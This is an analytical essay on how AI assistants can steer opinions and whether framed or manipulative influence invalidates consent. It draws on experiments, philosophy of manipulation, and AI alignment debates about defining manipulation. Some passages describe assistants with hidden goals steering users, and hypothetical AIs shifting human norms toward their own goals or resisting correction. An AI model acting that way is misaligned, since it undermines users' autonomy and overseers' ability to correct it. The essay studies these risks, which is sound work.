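Warning people about an attempt to steer them doesn't seem to protect them much. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people used a writing tool to write about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. The tool suggested how to continue their sentences, and its suggestions favoured one side. The writers' own attitudes shifted towards that side without their noticing. Neither telling them about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards stopped the shift.

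Autocomplete is an awkward case for consent because it may influence people without any open argument or request for their agreement. Ana might start typing a reply to her bank, accept three suggested words, and find that she has written something slightly more enthusiastic than she meant. She still chooses to send it as her own message and, if the experiments are right, may come to believe it a little more.

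The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) provides the best evidence that it can. The study followed 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. People who delegated more of the work finished more of it but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, even though this meant finishing less.

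Twenty people are too few to settle the matter, and the result contradicts the other studies less than it seems to. An expert can find the error in an invalid solution. In Anthropic's trial there was no error to find, only a preference that looked like advice. The physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study did face real errors, but the AI was steering them toward those errors. Expertise may protect people better against an assistant's accidental errors than against deliberate steering.

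### Answers that change without a persuader

To show that an AI changed someone's answer, we need to know how much the answer would have changed anyway. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this for a moral question on which one might expect steady answers. They described two imaginary kidney patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life each patient would gain, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes.

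Participants saw 60 such pairs in each session, for up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own most common answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the two patients were hard to choose between.

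That understates how often two answers will conflict. If Ruth randomly departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, two of her answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent. Someone who wanted a particular answer from her on a hard case could ask a few times and stop when she gave it.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, to see whether people still followed the same rule. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people's rules became simpler because they stopped considering certain features. Others seemed to waver at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Models trained to predict people's choices made 5 to 16 per cent more errors on the unstable participants than on the stable ones.

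An AI trained on these answers has to decide which to follow. If Ruth changed her mind after thinking harder about kidney patients, it should probably follow her later answer, but if she was tired, it should ignore the change. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone often don't show which happened. Persuasion creates the same problem, because a record of Ruth's choices looks the same whether she reflected, got bored or spent ten minutes with a chatbot.

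The instability also makes the steering results less alarming. In the financial half of Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 61 per cent of decisions moved to an inferior option after a conversation with the adviser that had a hidden goal, but so did 28 per cent after a conversation with the neutral adviser. The hidden goal therefore accounts for about 33 of the 61 points, and the rest can be expected when people reconsider with well-meaning help.

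### Answers, beliefs and lasting preferences

A person's answer can change while her beliefs stay the same. An analyst who lets the agent weight the farms by production because it doesn't seem worth an argument may have changed only her answer. The arbitrary prices in Ariely and colleagues' experiment are similar, since participants are unlikely to have learned anything about keyboards from their social security numbers. Researchers could check whether beliefs changed by asking the question again in a different form, without the adviser, but few of the experiments on AI advice have done so.

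Changing what people think of an adviser may also fail to change what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people entered a lottery for 97 pounds and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they were talking to a human or a machine. People found the AI's advice more convincing than the human's, but neither changed how much they gave on average. If advisers argued for giving more in some conversations and less in others, donations could have changed in both directions without moving the average. The experiment is still a useful counterweight to those with imaginary purchases, because winners would have to give up real money.

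Beliefs show more lasting change. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some of their participants again a month after a ten-minute conversation, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift in political attitudes remained. Most of the effect had faded, but what remained was more than a momentary error in stating a view. The effects of choice blindness can last too. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions. Those who accepted it still leaned towards the altered view a week later, particularly if they had explained why they held it.

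The evidence that lasting preferences (what people want across many situations and over years) can be steered comes so far from mathematical models and simulations. In these, conspiracy theories turn Bob into a believer, and small nudges slowly narrow a person's wishes. Experiments lasting an hour or even a month can't show whether an AI companion would do the same to a real person over ten years, and its influence would be hard to separate from the drift that Keswani and colleagues found within two weeks.

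How much it matters whether an effect lasts depends on what the answer is used for. A company that trains an AI on people's ratings wants to know what they will still endorse later, so an effect that fades is mostly noise to it. But a brief effect can be enough to get someone's permission. Ana has to agree to the deposit only once. If the assistant can change her view for the ten minutes it takes to sign, her money is locked up for a year, even if she changes her mind by the evening.

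## When does influence make consent invalid?

An assistant can get Ana to agree for the ten minutes it takes to sign, without lying to her. Whether her agreement gives permission depends on what manipulation is and when it cancels consent, and philosophers disagree about both. On several leading accounts, an assistant that chooses its words purely to get a yes is manipulating her, but it doesn't follow that her consent is void. Every question has to be worded somehow, and if the influence of wording were enough to void consent, patients' consent to surgery would often be invalid.

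### A message with nothing false in it

Suppose again that the assistant's model predicts a 95 per cent chance that Ana will accept the deposit if the message opens with the interest, and an 85 per cent chance if it opens with the withdrawal penalty. The assistant opens with the interest, describes it in three sentences and states the penalty plainly at the end. Ana reads the whole message and agrees.

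If the forecasts are accurate for savers like Ana, between 10 and 15 in 100 of them would accept the message in this order but refuse it if it opened with the penalty. The figure is 10 if nobody would do the reverse, and 15 if everyone who would refuse the penalty-first message would accept this one. Most savers would therefore have agreed to either message, and Ana's yes doesn't show whether she is one of them.

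### What manipulation is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes everyday manipulation, such as a guilt trip, from the wholesale reprogramming of a person, as in Pereboom's story of Professor Plum. Everyday manipulation is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but the same is true of many harmless kinds of influence, and it is hard to say what distinguishes manipulation from them.

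One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt worthless and insecure. A teenager who knew why an advert had appeared just then would probably see it differently. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, uses nearly the same definition. But people commonly call nagging manipulative, even though a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone hides neither the influence nor its purpose.

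Another answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such adverts worked that well. Hardly any ordinary manipulation is like that. The victim of a guilt trip, for example, does deliberate. But if the definition covers every non-rational influence on deliberation, it also covers dressing up for a date and graphic warnings about smoking. Renzo avoids both problems by arguing that a manipulator uses the victim's reasoning instead of bypassing it. On his account, manipulation means intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many kinds of reasons, including moral and self-interested ones, and that it is unclear which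 kind a manipulator must interfere with.

The philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation in 1996 as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. Emotional blackmail is harder to fit under the definition. If Irving will sulk for a week unless Tonya does what he wants, she may understand the situation accurately and still give in. Noggle replied in 2025 that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That explains some cases, but giving in might be Tonya's most sensible option.

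Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk focus on how the influencer chooses a method. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, while Klenk defines it as careless influence, in which someone uses a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk's account suits software particularly well because it doesn't require an intent to mislead. A program can test notifications and keep whichever ones bring people back, without regard to whether they have a reason to come back. But Klenk's definition may be too broad. A job applicant who wears a suit because it improves his chances, without considering whether it reveals any reason to hire him, meets the definition but is hardly manipulating the interviewer.

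In 2024, the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed a test under which an AI's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which means roughly that they have the relevant information and enough time to think. Under this test, a chatbot manipulates someone if it sells her a loan she would reject after an hour with the full terms, even if everything it says is true. The test also counts some honest mistakes as manipulation, which is expected because Tarsney intended it to be stricter than the standard we apply to people. A more worrying problem is that an assistant could pass the test even if it sulked until Ana took a deposit she would have chosen anyway. The test also assumes that people would give one definite answer under better conditions. If the order of the facts still affected Ana's choice after a day's thought,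 there might be no such answer.

### Where the verdicts split

The table applies these accounts to the assistant's message. "Suits her" means Ana would choose the deposit if she had all the facts and enough time.

| Account | If the deposit suits her | If it doesn't suit her | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Manipulation | Whether Ana could easily notice how the order affects her |
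| Bypassing reason | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Whether she deliberated at all |
| Subverting reason (Renzo) | Manipulation if she agrees for the wrong reason | Manipulation | Whether the assistant meant to distort her response to her reasons |
| Faulty mental states (Noggle) | Depends on her starting point | Probably manipulation | Whether the penalty gets too little of her attention |
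| Carelessness about reasons (Gorin, Klenk) | Manipulation | Manipulation | How the assistant chose the order |
| Better conditions (Tarsney) | Not manipulation | Manipulation | What she would choose on reflection |

Noggle's account gives the least obvious result, because the same message could manipulate one customer and help another. If Ana tends to skim over penalties, putting the interest first makes her attention worse. If the word "penalty" frightens her so much that she stops reading, putting the interest first may help her weigh the two properly. Supporters of this kind of account disagree about whether the influencer's own standards or objective ones determine if a mental state is faulty. An assistant trained only to get agreement may have no standards of its own for what Ana should pay attention to.

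We can test whether prediction or purpose makes the assistant's influence manipulative by changing one and keeping the other. Suppose a bank clerk opens with the interest because his script tells him to, and the bank wrote the script that way because it sells. He makes no prediction about Ana, but almost everything in the table applies to the bank's message as it did to the assistant's. Now suppose the assistant keeps its model of Ana but uses it to find the order that makes her most likely to agree if the deposit suits her and to refuse if it doesn't. The assistant predicts as much as before, but on Renzo's, Gorin's and Klenk's accounts it no longer manipulates her. On the hidden-influence view it still might, because Ana still can't see how the order affects her. This seems to be a weakness of that view.

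So the assistant's purpose matters more, meaning the rule by which it chooses its words. Prediction makes that rule effective and also rules out ignorance as an excuse. The clerk may not know that the order makes a difference, but the assistant has calculated how much.

"Purpose" may seem the wrong word for software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to treat an algorithm that finds manipulative tactics its designers never foresaw. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or hold its designers responsible for not taking enough care. The designers' lack of care seems most useful for judging consent, because the company seeking Ana's permission would benefit from it.

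### Ninety per cent survive

Even if someone manipulated Ana, her consent may still be valid. If a friend flatters you into lending him your car, you have still lent it. Manipulation can also be justified without producing consent. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may be acting rightly, even though the terrorist hasn't consented to anything. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent, but they disagree about which influences are manipulative. Framing is their hardest case because nobody can avoid it altogether.

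In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery was chosen by 82 per cent of those who saw how many people survive each treatment, but by only 56 per cent of those who saw the same figures given as deaths. Framing effects have held up better than many findings from the same era, and *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) contrasts them with results about subtle cues that psychologists once grouped with them. By the same reasoning as for Ana's message, of every 100 people shown the survival figures, between 26 and 44 chose surgery but would have chosen radiation if they had seen the mortality figures, which is between about a third and just over half of those who chose surgery.

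The philosopher Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that such patients' consent can't do what we expect of it. Suppose Ruth's surgeon tells her that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation. Hanna's argument then runs as follows:

1. Ruth agrees to the operation under this description.
2. She would have refused if the surgeon had said that 10 per cent of patients die.
3. Both descriptions are relevant to her decision, and they contain the same information.
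4. Her agreement under the first is a reason to think that she has waived her right not to be touched, and her disposition to refuse under the second is a reason to think that she hasn't.
5. Therefore, her actual answer doesn't determine whether the surgeon may operate.

More information won't help, because Ruth already has all of it. Asking what she would have said without the framing effect won't help either, if no neutral description would reveal it. Hanna therefore suggests we may have to reconsider whether consent waives rights at all. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes how American law has come to rely more on consent even as broader doubts about its moral force have grown.

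Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because being disposed to refuse is different from refusing. Ruth consented on both the behavioural and the mental-state view, because she said yes and meant it. What she would have said in a different conversation doesn't matter on either view. The philosopher Samuel Director, in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (2024), imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have ordered the steak if he had mentioned that instead. The customer still chose the salad, even though her choice depended on something trivial.

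Hanna could reply that the steak is a different option, whereas "10 per cent die" adds no new information and should make no difference. Director accepts that this is a better principle but rejects it too, because competent adults keep the right to decide for themselves even when they are irrational.

Even if framing did void Ruth's consent, the surgeon wouldn't be free to decide for her. Someone who hasn't validly consented keeps her right not to be touched, just as she would if nobody had asked her. The surgeon therefore lacks permission whether the framing leads Ruth to refuse or to give an invalid yes. The argument might show that doctors have permission less often than they think, but it doesn't give them a reason to operate on a patient who has refused.

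### Treating framing like ignorance

Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, argues that framing effects, like ignorance, invalidate consent in some settings but not in others. You can validly buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of a serious accident, even if you wouldn't have bought it had you known, but ignorance of a similar risk can invalidate your consent to surgery. Chwang tentatively gives two reasons for the difference. Medical decisions usually have higher stakes, and doctors know much more about the risks than patients can easily find out. He thinks both reasons apply to framing, since a patient whose answer varies with the wording isn't reasoning consistently, and somebody on a medical team should know about such effects.

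He considers three easy solutions and rejects them all. A doctor could ask what the patient would have decided if she were immune to framing, but nobody can find that out, and the patient has to actually give consent. The doctor could mention both survival and mortality, but then the patient may be swayed by whichever comes first. Or the doctor could show a pie chart with 90 per cent in one colour, but some patients may pay more attention to red than to blue, and there is no reason to think a chart reveals what they really want any better than words do.

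Chwang proposes removing the framing effect. A patient is free of it if she consents and would also have consented under any of the other descriptions. Doctors could help by explaining what framing does, with examples. Chwang cites one study in which telling people to think like a scientist reduced framing effects, and another in which asking people to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment in a short questionnaire eliminated them from medical decisions. If the effect persists, an honest effort to explain it might be enough, just as doctors can sometimes do no more than explain a risk clearly.

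Director is much more doubtful, citing the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's conclusion that there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them. The questionnaire avoids part of this problem because it changes what patients do before deciding instead of teaching them about psychology. But if different exercises led the same patient to different stable answers, her doctor would have to choose between exercises instead of between frames. Chwang replies that there is no evidence that this happens, that we don't demand perfect knowledge from patients either, and that doctors only have to deal with the most important effects.

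On this view, Ana's consent would be sound if she would have agreed whichever message she received. Between 80 and 85 savers in 100 would have. The assistant's choice of order does not change these people's answers, although it may still show something unattractive about how the assistant treats them.

### Who did the influencing?

Suppose Ruth agrees to the operation because she is in a good mood on a sunny morning. In a second version, she agrees after her sister, who badly wants her to have it, has spent a week telling her about patients who recovered. In a third, the surgeon chooses which survival figure to quote because he expects it to make her agree. Ruth's state of mind could be much the same in all three cases. If the validity of her consent depended only on her state of mind, her consent would then be equally valid or equally invalid in each.

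Many philosophers think the conduct of the person asking for consent also matters. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer treat consent as a transaction in which the person seeking it has duties, including a duty to disclose. Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum argue that someone who deceives you about a matter that is yours to decide violates a duty not to interfere with your decision. American contract law also considers the other party's conduct. If the seller of a house lies about termites, the buyers can usually cancel the sale. They usually can't cancel if a stranger told them the lie and the seller had no reason to know about it and has already relied on the deal.

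This explains why Director's waiter seems unreasonable. Nobody steered the customer towards the salad, so she has no complaint against anyone, and refusing to serve her would only frustrate her choice. She would have a complaint if the waiter had mentioned the salad first after calculating that this would make her order the most expensive item on the menu, though few people would cancel the order over it.

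Accidental influence can still void consent if it prevents one of the usual conditions, such as understanding, from being met. If a noisy trolley makes Ruth hear "1 per cent" instead of "10 per cent", she doesn't understand the risk, and a surgeon who notices has to correct her. But if she understands everything and her mood or the weather merely tips a close decision, her consent stands. Deliberate influence by the surgeon could plausibly void it at a lower threshold, because he is the one relying on her answer. If he kept trying new descriptions until she agreed, he would be ignoring her refusals, and on Renzo's account of consent that insensitivity is itself a defect.

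Ana's assistant both advises her and seeks her permission on the company's behalf. Chwang mentions a proposal by Steven Joffe and Robert Truog that consent has to be informed in medicine because doctors act as their patients' advisers and owe them loyalty. A bicycle seller has no such role. If this is right, the company can't defend the assistant by pointing out that salespeople put the good news first. Customers expect that from a salesperson, but Ana relies on the assistant because she expects it to be on her side.

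### Nudging in the clinic

Some bioethicists think doctors should use framing deliberately. In 2013, Shlomo Cohen argued that they may nudge patients towards treatment that benefits them. One of his arguments, drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, is that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and framing is neither. Chwang replies that this assumes what needs proving. Someone who takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeable mood doesn't coerce or deceive her either, but her consent is plainly invalid.

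Director agrees with Cohen's conclusion and gives an example very close to Ana's. A furniture seller truthfully tells a customer that 90 per cent of his couches last more than five years, because he knows this will sell better than saying that 10 per cent do not. The customer buys one. Director thinks her consent is obviously valid, and that denying it would invalidate much ordinary commerce. He accepts that doctors have a duty to benefit their patients that sellers mostly lack. A doctor who framed a harmful operation attractively would violate that duty, but Director thinks this would be wrong because of the harm, not necessarily because the patient's consent was defective.

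He also argues that because some frame is unavoidable, whatever is wrong with framing applies equally to every option and can't count against any of them, so the doctor might as well choose the frame that helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of argument with a story about Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. Director replies that the story only shows we shouldn't nudge people into harm.

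That reply overlooks that people who must use some frame can still avoid choosing it for the answer it will produce. A hospital could give every patient the same tested leaflet, or a surgeon could present whichever figure he happened to think of first. Each would influence some patients, but nobody would have picked the influence to get a yes. So the wrong that worries critics of nudging is avoidable, and Director needs his other argument, that choosing a frame to get a yes doesn't undermine consent.

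Director has a stronger case when the nudge steers the patient toward what she already wants. Suppose Ruth has told her surgeon that she wants above all to live longer, and he knows the operation is her best chance. If the mortality figure would frighten her out of it, giving her the survival figure helps her act on her own values. But the surgeon has to be right about those values, and if he is paid for each operation, he has a financial incentive to misjudge them. Director assumes that doctors act in good faith and discuss the options with their patients. We can't take either assumption for granted with an AI assistant whose maker earns a commission.

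Patients may not mind being nudged as much as philosophers fear. Director cites a 2015 study in which people generally approved of nudges towards healthier behaviour if they trusted the intentions behind them. But the study was based on interviews with only 21 people, and people can approve of nudges in general without consenting to a particular one.

### What people count as consent

Ordinary judgements about consent are more permissive than most theories of it. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) asked American adults to read short stories in which someone agrees to something they would have refused if they hadn't been lied to. The participants rated how far that person had consented, from 0 to 100. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank falsely tells her that he is single. In another, a surgeon tells a patient that his insurance will cover an ankle operation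 when it won't.

| What happens | Average consent rating |
|---|---|
| Police lie about what they are searching a flat for | 82 |
| A man lies about being married to get sex | 77 |
| A seller lies about termites in a house | 73 |
| A researcher lies about the purpose of a study | 73 |
| A surgeon lies about insurance cover | 67 |
| A man with HIV lies about it and infects his partner | 49 |
| A man threatens to reveal a woman's secret unless she has sex with him | 31 |
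| A man pretends to be his twin brother to get sex | 26 |

The samples for the first six stories ranged from 48 to 100 people. Participants thought badly of the liars, giving Frank 85 out of 100 for wrongness and 13 for likeability, but they still thought Ellen had consented. They gave victims of threats much lower consent ratings, which suggests that they were not simply counting any yes as consent.

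Sommers checked this with another story, in which a surgeon could fix a patient's bunion while she is already under anaesthetic for something else. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. About half of the 101 participants read that the surgeon truthfully told her it would not, she said no, and he fixed the bunion anyway. The rest read that he lied and told her it would, and she said yes. Participants' ratings of her consent averaged 8 in the first version and 42 in the second, and they thought the lying surgeon deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes. They therefore gave some moral weight to a yes based on a lie. But 42 is below the midpoint, and when participants voted as jurors, 60 per cent found the lying surgeon liable for battery, compared with 69 per cent for the honest one. So the evidence that people accept consent obtained by deception is weaker for surgery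 than Sommers's general conclusion suggests.

A last experiment, with 604 people, tested which lies people think undermine consent. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants them to learn something. Some participants read that the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything new. Others read that he lied about which part of the body he would examine, saying it would be Brett's abdomen and then examining his ears. Participants recognised that Brett cared more about the teaching, but they thought the lie about the body part did more damage to his consent. They seem to give more weight to whether a person agreed to this kind of act than to whether it served that person's purposes.

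None of these experiments tested true statements arranged in a persuasive order. But if many people think consent is still valid after a lie about termites, they would probably think it is valid after a message that mentions the penalty last. By contrast, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making. Sommers doesn't claim that the public is right, and she warns that victims of deception may fail to complain because they think they gave up their rights by agreeing.

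*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) helps to explain these judgements. Philosophers usually hold that valid consent has to be autonomous, which involves making an informed and rational choice based on one's own values. Someone can have the capacity to choose this way and not use it, for example by deciding on a whim. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers varied the capacity and its use separately in stories about sex, medicine and police searches. Participants were less likely to regard a character's consent as valid when she lacked the capacity. When she had the capacity but didn't use it, they were no less likely to regard her consent as valid, even if her decision was irrational. Whether she decided autonomously did seem to affect how wrong they thought it was to act on her consent.

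By this standard, Ana's consent is probably valid. She could weigh the interest against the penalty, even if the order of the message kept her from doing it well. People could still think the assistant had wronged her by exploiting the order's effect on her. An assistant built to require only the consent that most people regard as valid could therefore steer people a great deal.

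## Can manipulation be defined for an AI that foresees human responses?

Philosophers' accounts of manipulation rely on someone to judge whether a message distorted Ana's reasoning or had the wrong purpose. An assistant designed not to manipulate her needs a more exact definition, because it has to apply the definition itself and may foresee her response to everything it could tell her. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if it works like a human brain, doubts that a suitable definition exists. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will and may not restrain an AI that has a more accurate one.

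### A will with no cause behind it

Byrnes starts with people's tendency to treat their own reactions as properties of things. Someone who dislikes a smell, for example, calls the smell itself disgusting. When a person or an animal surprises us, we likewise feel that the unpredictability is in them. If their surprising movements keep leading to the same result, we say that they want that result. We can predict that a woman will drink her coffee, for instance, without predicting exactly how she will reach for it. He thinks this leads us to imagine a self whose wants cause its actions but have no causes of their own. Discovering what causes a want then feels like losing some freedom. Someone who learns that an empty stomach releases a hunger hormone may feel that the hormone is partly in charge.

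The argument then runs as follows:

1. People think of a free choice as one that starts with the chooser's will, which nothing further back has caused.
2. They call a choice manipulated when its causes seem to start with someone else's will. If Ahmed presses a button because a colleague lied about what it does, we trace the press back to the colleague.
3. In reality every choice has earlier causes, and a system that models people well will see them.
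4. To such a system, no choice starts with the chooser in the way step 1 requires, so it can't separate manipulated choices from the rest on this basis.
5. Therefore, a desire not to manipulate people may restrain an AI less and less as its model of them improves.

Experiments on perfect prediction give the first step mixed support. Most participants called Jill's vote free even though it had been perfectly predicted, which counts against the claim that finding the causes of a choice feels like losing freedom. But many of them also thought she could still have voted differently, as if nothing earlier had settled her choice.

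Byrnes explains step 4 by comparing the AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who never wonders whether the rocks are expressing themselves or giving in to pressure. An AI that understood people well enough might likewise regard advice and manipulation as two ways of moving an object.

Step 5 needs more support, because people can function well despite mistaken intuitions. The Moon seems to follow you as you walk home, but NASA engineers can still plot a course to it because they leave that intuition out of their calculations. An AI could similarly keep the ordinary idea of manipulation but not use it when planning what to tell people. Byrnes adds that people who are good at influencing others rarely see themselves as manipulators, and that they write books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Whether we call something counsel or manipulation depends partly on whether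 we like it, so an AI with some other goal could gradually shift people's norms towards that goal and think of every step as helpful advice.

He presents all this as his current guess. He also considers a more hopeful possibility, in which a young AI develops the same intuitions about free will that people have and does a lot of useful work before outgrowing them.

### Definitions that might replace the intuition

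Many everyday ideas about physics are also wrong in detail but roughly match something exact. Byrnes therefore looks for an exact idea that could replace the ordinary notion of manipulation.

One proposal is to compare what a person values after dealing with the AI with what she would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and to penalise any difference. Max Harms suggested this in 2024 as a stopgap, and admitted that it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who might learn from it. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what a person wants. In a comment on the essay, Harms replied that facts usually change her plans without changing her values. When he heard that an accident had closed his route home, for example, he took a detour, but he still wanted to get home. Under his proposal, an AI may tell you that the shop is shut, but it shouldn't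 tell you harrowing stories about pigs that change how much you care about them. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but he doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

Another weakness of Harms's baseline is that it includes whatever other people would have done to Ana while the AI did nothing. If a fraudster is slowly winning her trust, an assistant that restores her earlier caution moves her away from the baseline.

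Under a second candidate definition, an AI manipulates a person when it moves her away from the conclusions she would reach after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and counsels her when it moves her towards them. Byrnes thinks this definition is worth considering, but he asks whether such reflection has a definite result, whether someone with unlimited time would go mad, and whether we would like what she concluded. An AI that served these hypothetical conclusions might also resist her attempts to correct it now.

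The third candidate is empowerment, which Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, proposed as nearly the whole goal of a safe AI. People want different things, but almost everyone benefits from having more options, so an AI could help them without a detailed model of their values. The version of the measure that he prefers is

empowerment = max I(A; S).

Here A is what the person does, S is the later state of the world, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. In a world without chance, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. If Ana can use her savings in eight ways next month, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If they are in the one-year deposit, she can only leave them there or pay the penalty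 to withdraw them, so she has 1 bit. An assistant that maximised her empowerment over the next month would therefore tend to avoid locking up her money.

But suppose the assistant talks her into one of the eight uses. The other seven are still available, so she still has 3 bits, even if she would never have chosen that use without the assistant's influence. Cannell describes a related problem in an experiment where one program learned to open doors for another without knowing the other's goal. When the helper planned only a short way ahead, though, it blocked the other program from entering a tunnel that led to that program's reward, because the program would have had fewer options inside.

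Byrnes read Cannell as hoping that an AI would learn what manipulation is from its own case and then apply this to people. He doubted this would work, because an AI that wants only paperclips can easily define manipulation as anything that would make it want fewer paperclips, whereas people are still working out what they want and care how that process goes. Cannell replied in the comments that this was not quite his view. He expects a powerful AI to have a notion of its own empowerment, but he thinks this alone would make it dangerous. He agreed that empowerment isn't the same as freedom from manipulation, and that an AI might find that manipulating people is the best way to increase their options in the long run. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

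The AI safety researcher Abram Demski discussed a fourth candidate in 2022 under the name "Vingean agency". Something is a Vingean agent relative to an observer if the observer can predict the result of its actions better than the actions themselves. A novice playing a chess grandmaster, for example, expects to lose but can't say which moves will beat him. This definition formalizes the intuition about surprise, and it remains useful even though a better-informed observer would be less surprised. Physicists likewise find temperature useful even though an all-knowing observer could track every particle instead. Byrnes finds the idea interesting but unsuitable for identifying manipulation. If an AI brainwashed him into wanting paperclips and he then made them by an ingenious plan, he would still be a Vingean agent, because the definition concerns how a person pursues her goals and not whether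 manipulation changed them.

### An AI that doesn't care what you decide

The candidate Byrnes finds most appealing is an AI that gives people relevant information without aiming at any particular effect on what they want. Ana might change her mind after hearing from such an assistant, but it wouldn't have picked its words for that purpose. This proposal resembles the accounts that define manipulation by how the influencer chose the method.

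He rejects it because he wants future AI systems to explain difficult truths, especially about the dangers of AI. He doesn't think an AI could teach anyone something new and counterintuitive without caring whether they understood, since a good teacher notices where a student is confused and looks for a better explanation. What people believe also affects what they want.

One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand its evidence and arguments, without aiming for them to accept the conclusion. This seems a good answer to much of the objection. The assistant could keep rewording its message until Ana can say what the penalty is and when she would have to pay it, then stop, whether she says yes or no. It may foresee her decision, but foreseeing an effect is different from choosing words to produce it. Another commenter proposed that an AI should influence people's beliefs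 only on questions they have asked it. If it worried that they were heading for a bad decision, it would say so openly in a note instead of changing how it framed the discussion.

An assistant that aims at understanding still has to choose what to explain. If it made sure Ana understood everything about interest but never mentioned flats, it could influence her decision considerably. Sincerity isn't enough either. A third commenter pointed out that a conspiracy theorist may be just as eager for you to understand.

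Other designs restrict several simpler things instead of defining manipulation. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and, last, doing its actual task. Truthfulness would rule out many ordinary tricks, but not the assistant's message to Ana, in which every sentence was true. And Byrnes doesn't think limiting impact helps to identify manipulation, because good advice can also have a large impact on what someone does.

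### Wants that have causes

Several readers of Byrnes's essay replied that the idea of manipulation doesn't require an uncaused will. One used control theory, the branch of engineering that covers devices such as thermostats. A thermostat controls the temperature because it acts to reduce the gap between the actual temperature and a set value. This description is precise, and we can still ask what caused the thermostat to work that way. If wanting is a more complicated kind of control, wants can be real even if they have causes.

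Another commenter defined deception as telling someone falsehoods or partial truths that predictably lead to false beliefs, which the person then acts on in ways that serve the deceiver's preferences. The definition depends on beliefs and preferences, both of which an AI could find in an accurate model of a person.

A third commenter defended compatibilism, arguing that will and agency make sense in a deterministic world and that Byrnes's own description of how people decide comes close to the compatibilist view. On this account, if B manipulates A, A acts against her own wishes and in favour of B's, whether or not those wishes have causes. The commenter also questioned whether anyone knows that human decisions follow a deterministic algorithm.

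These replies seem right about step 4. A system that sees every cause of Ana's choice can still distinguish a choice that depends on her reasons from one that depends on somebody's intention to get a yes. Deery and Nahmias used the same distinction to separate Professor Plum from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Byrnes accepts that well-defined ideas overlap with the intuitive idea of manipulation. He says he discussed free will to make readers open to the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition. Nobody doubts that socks exist, even without a mathematical definition of a sock, but he thinks we shouldn't be as confident about manipulation.

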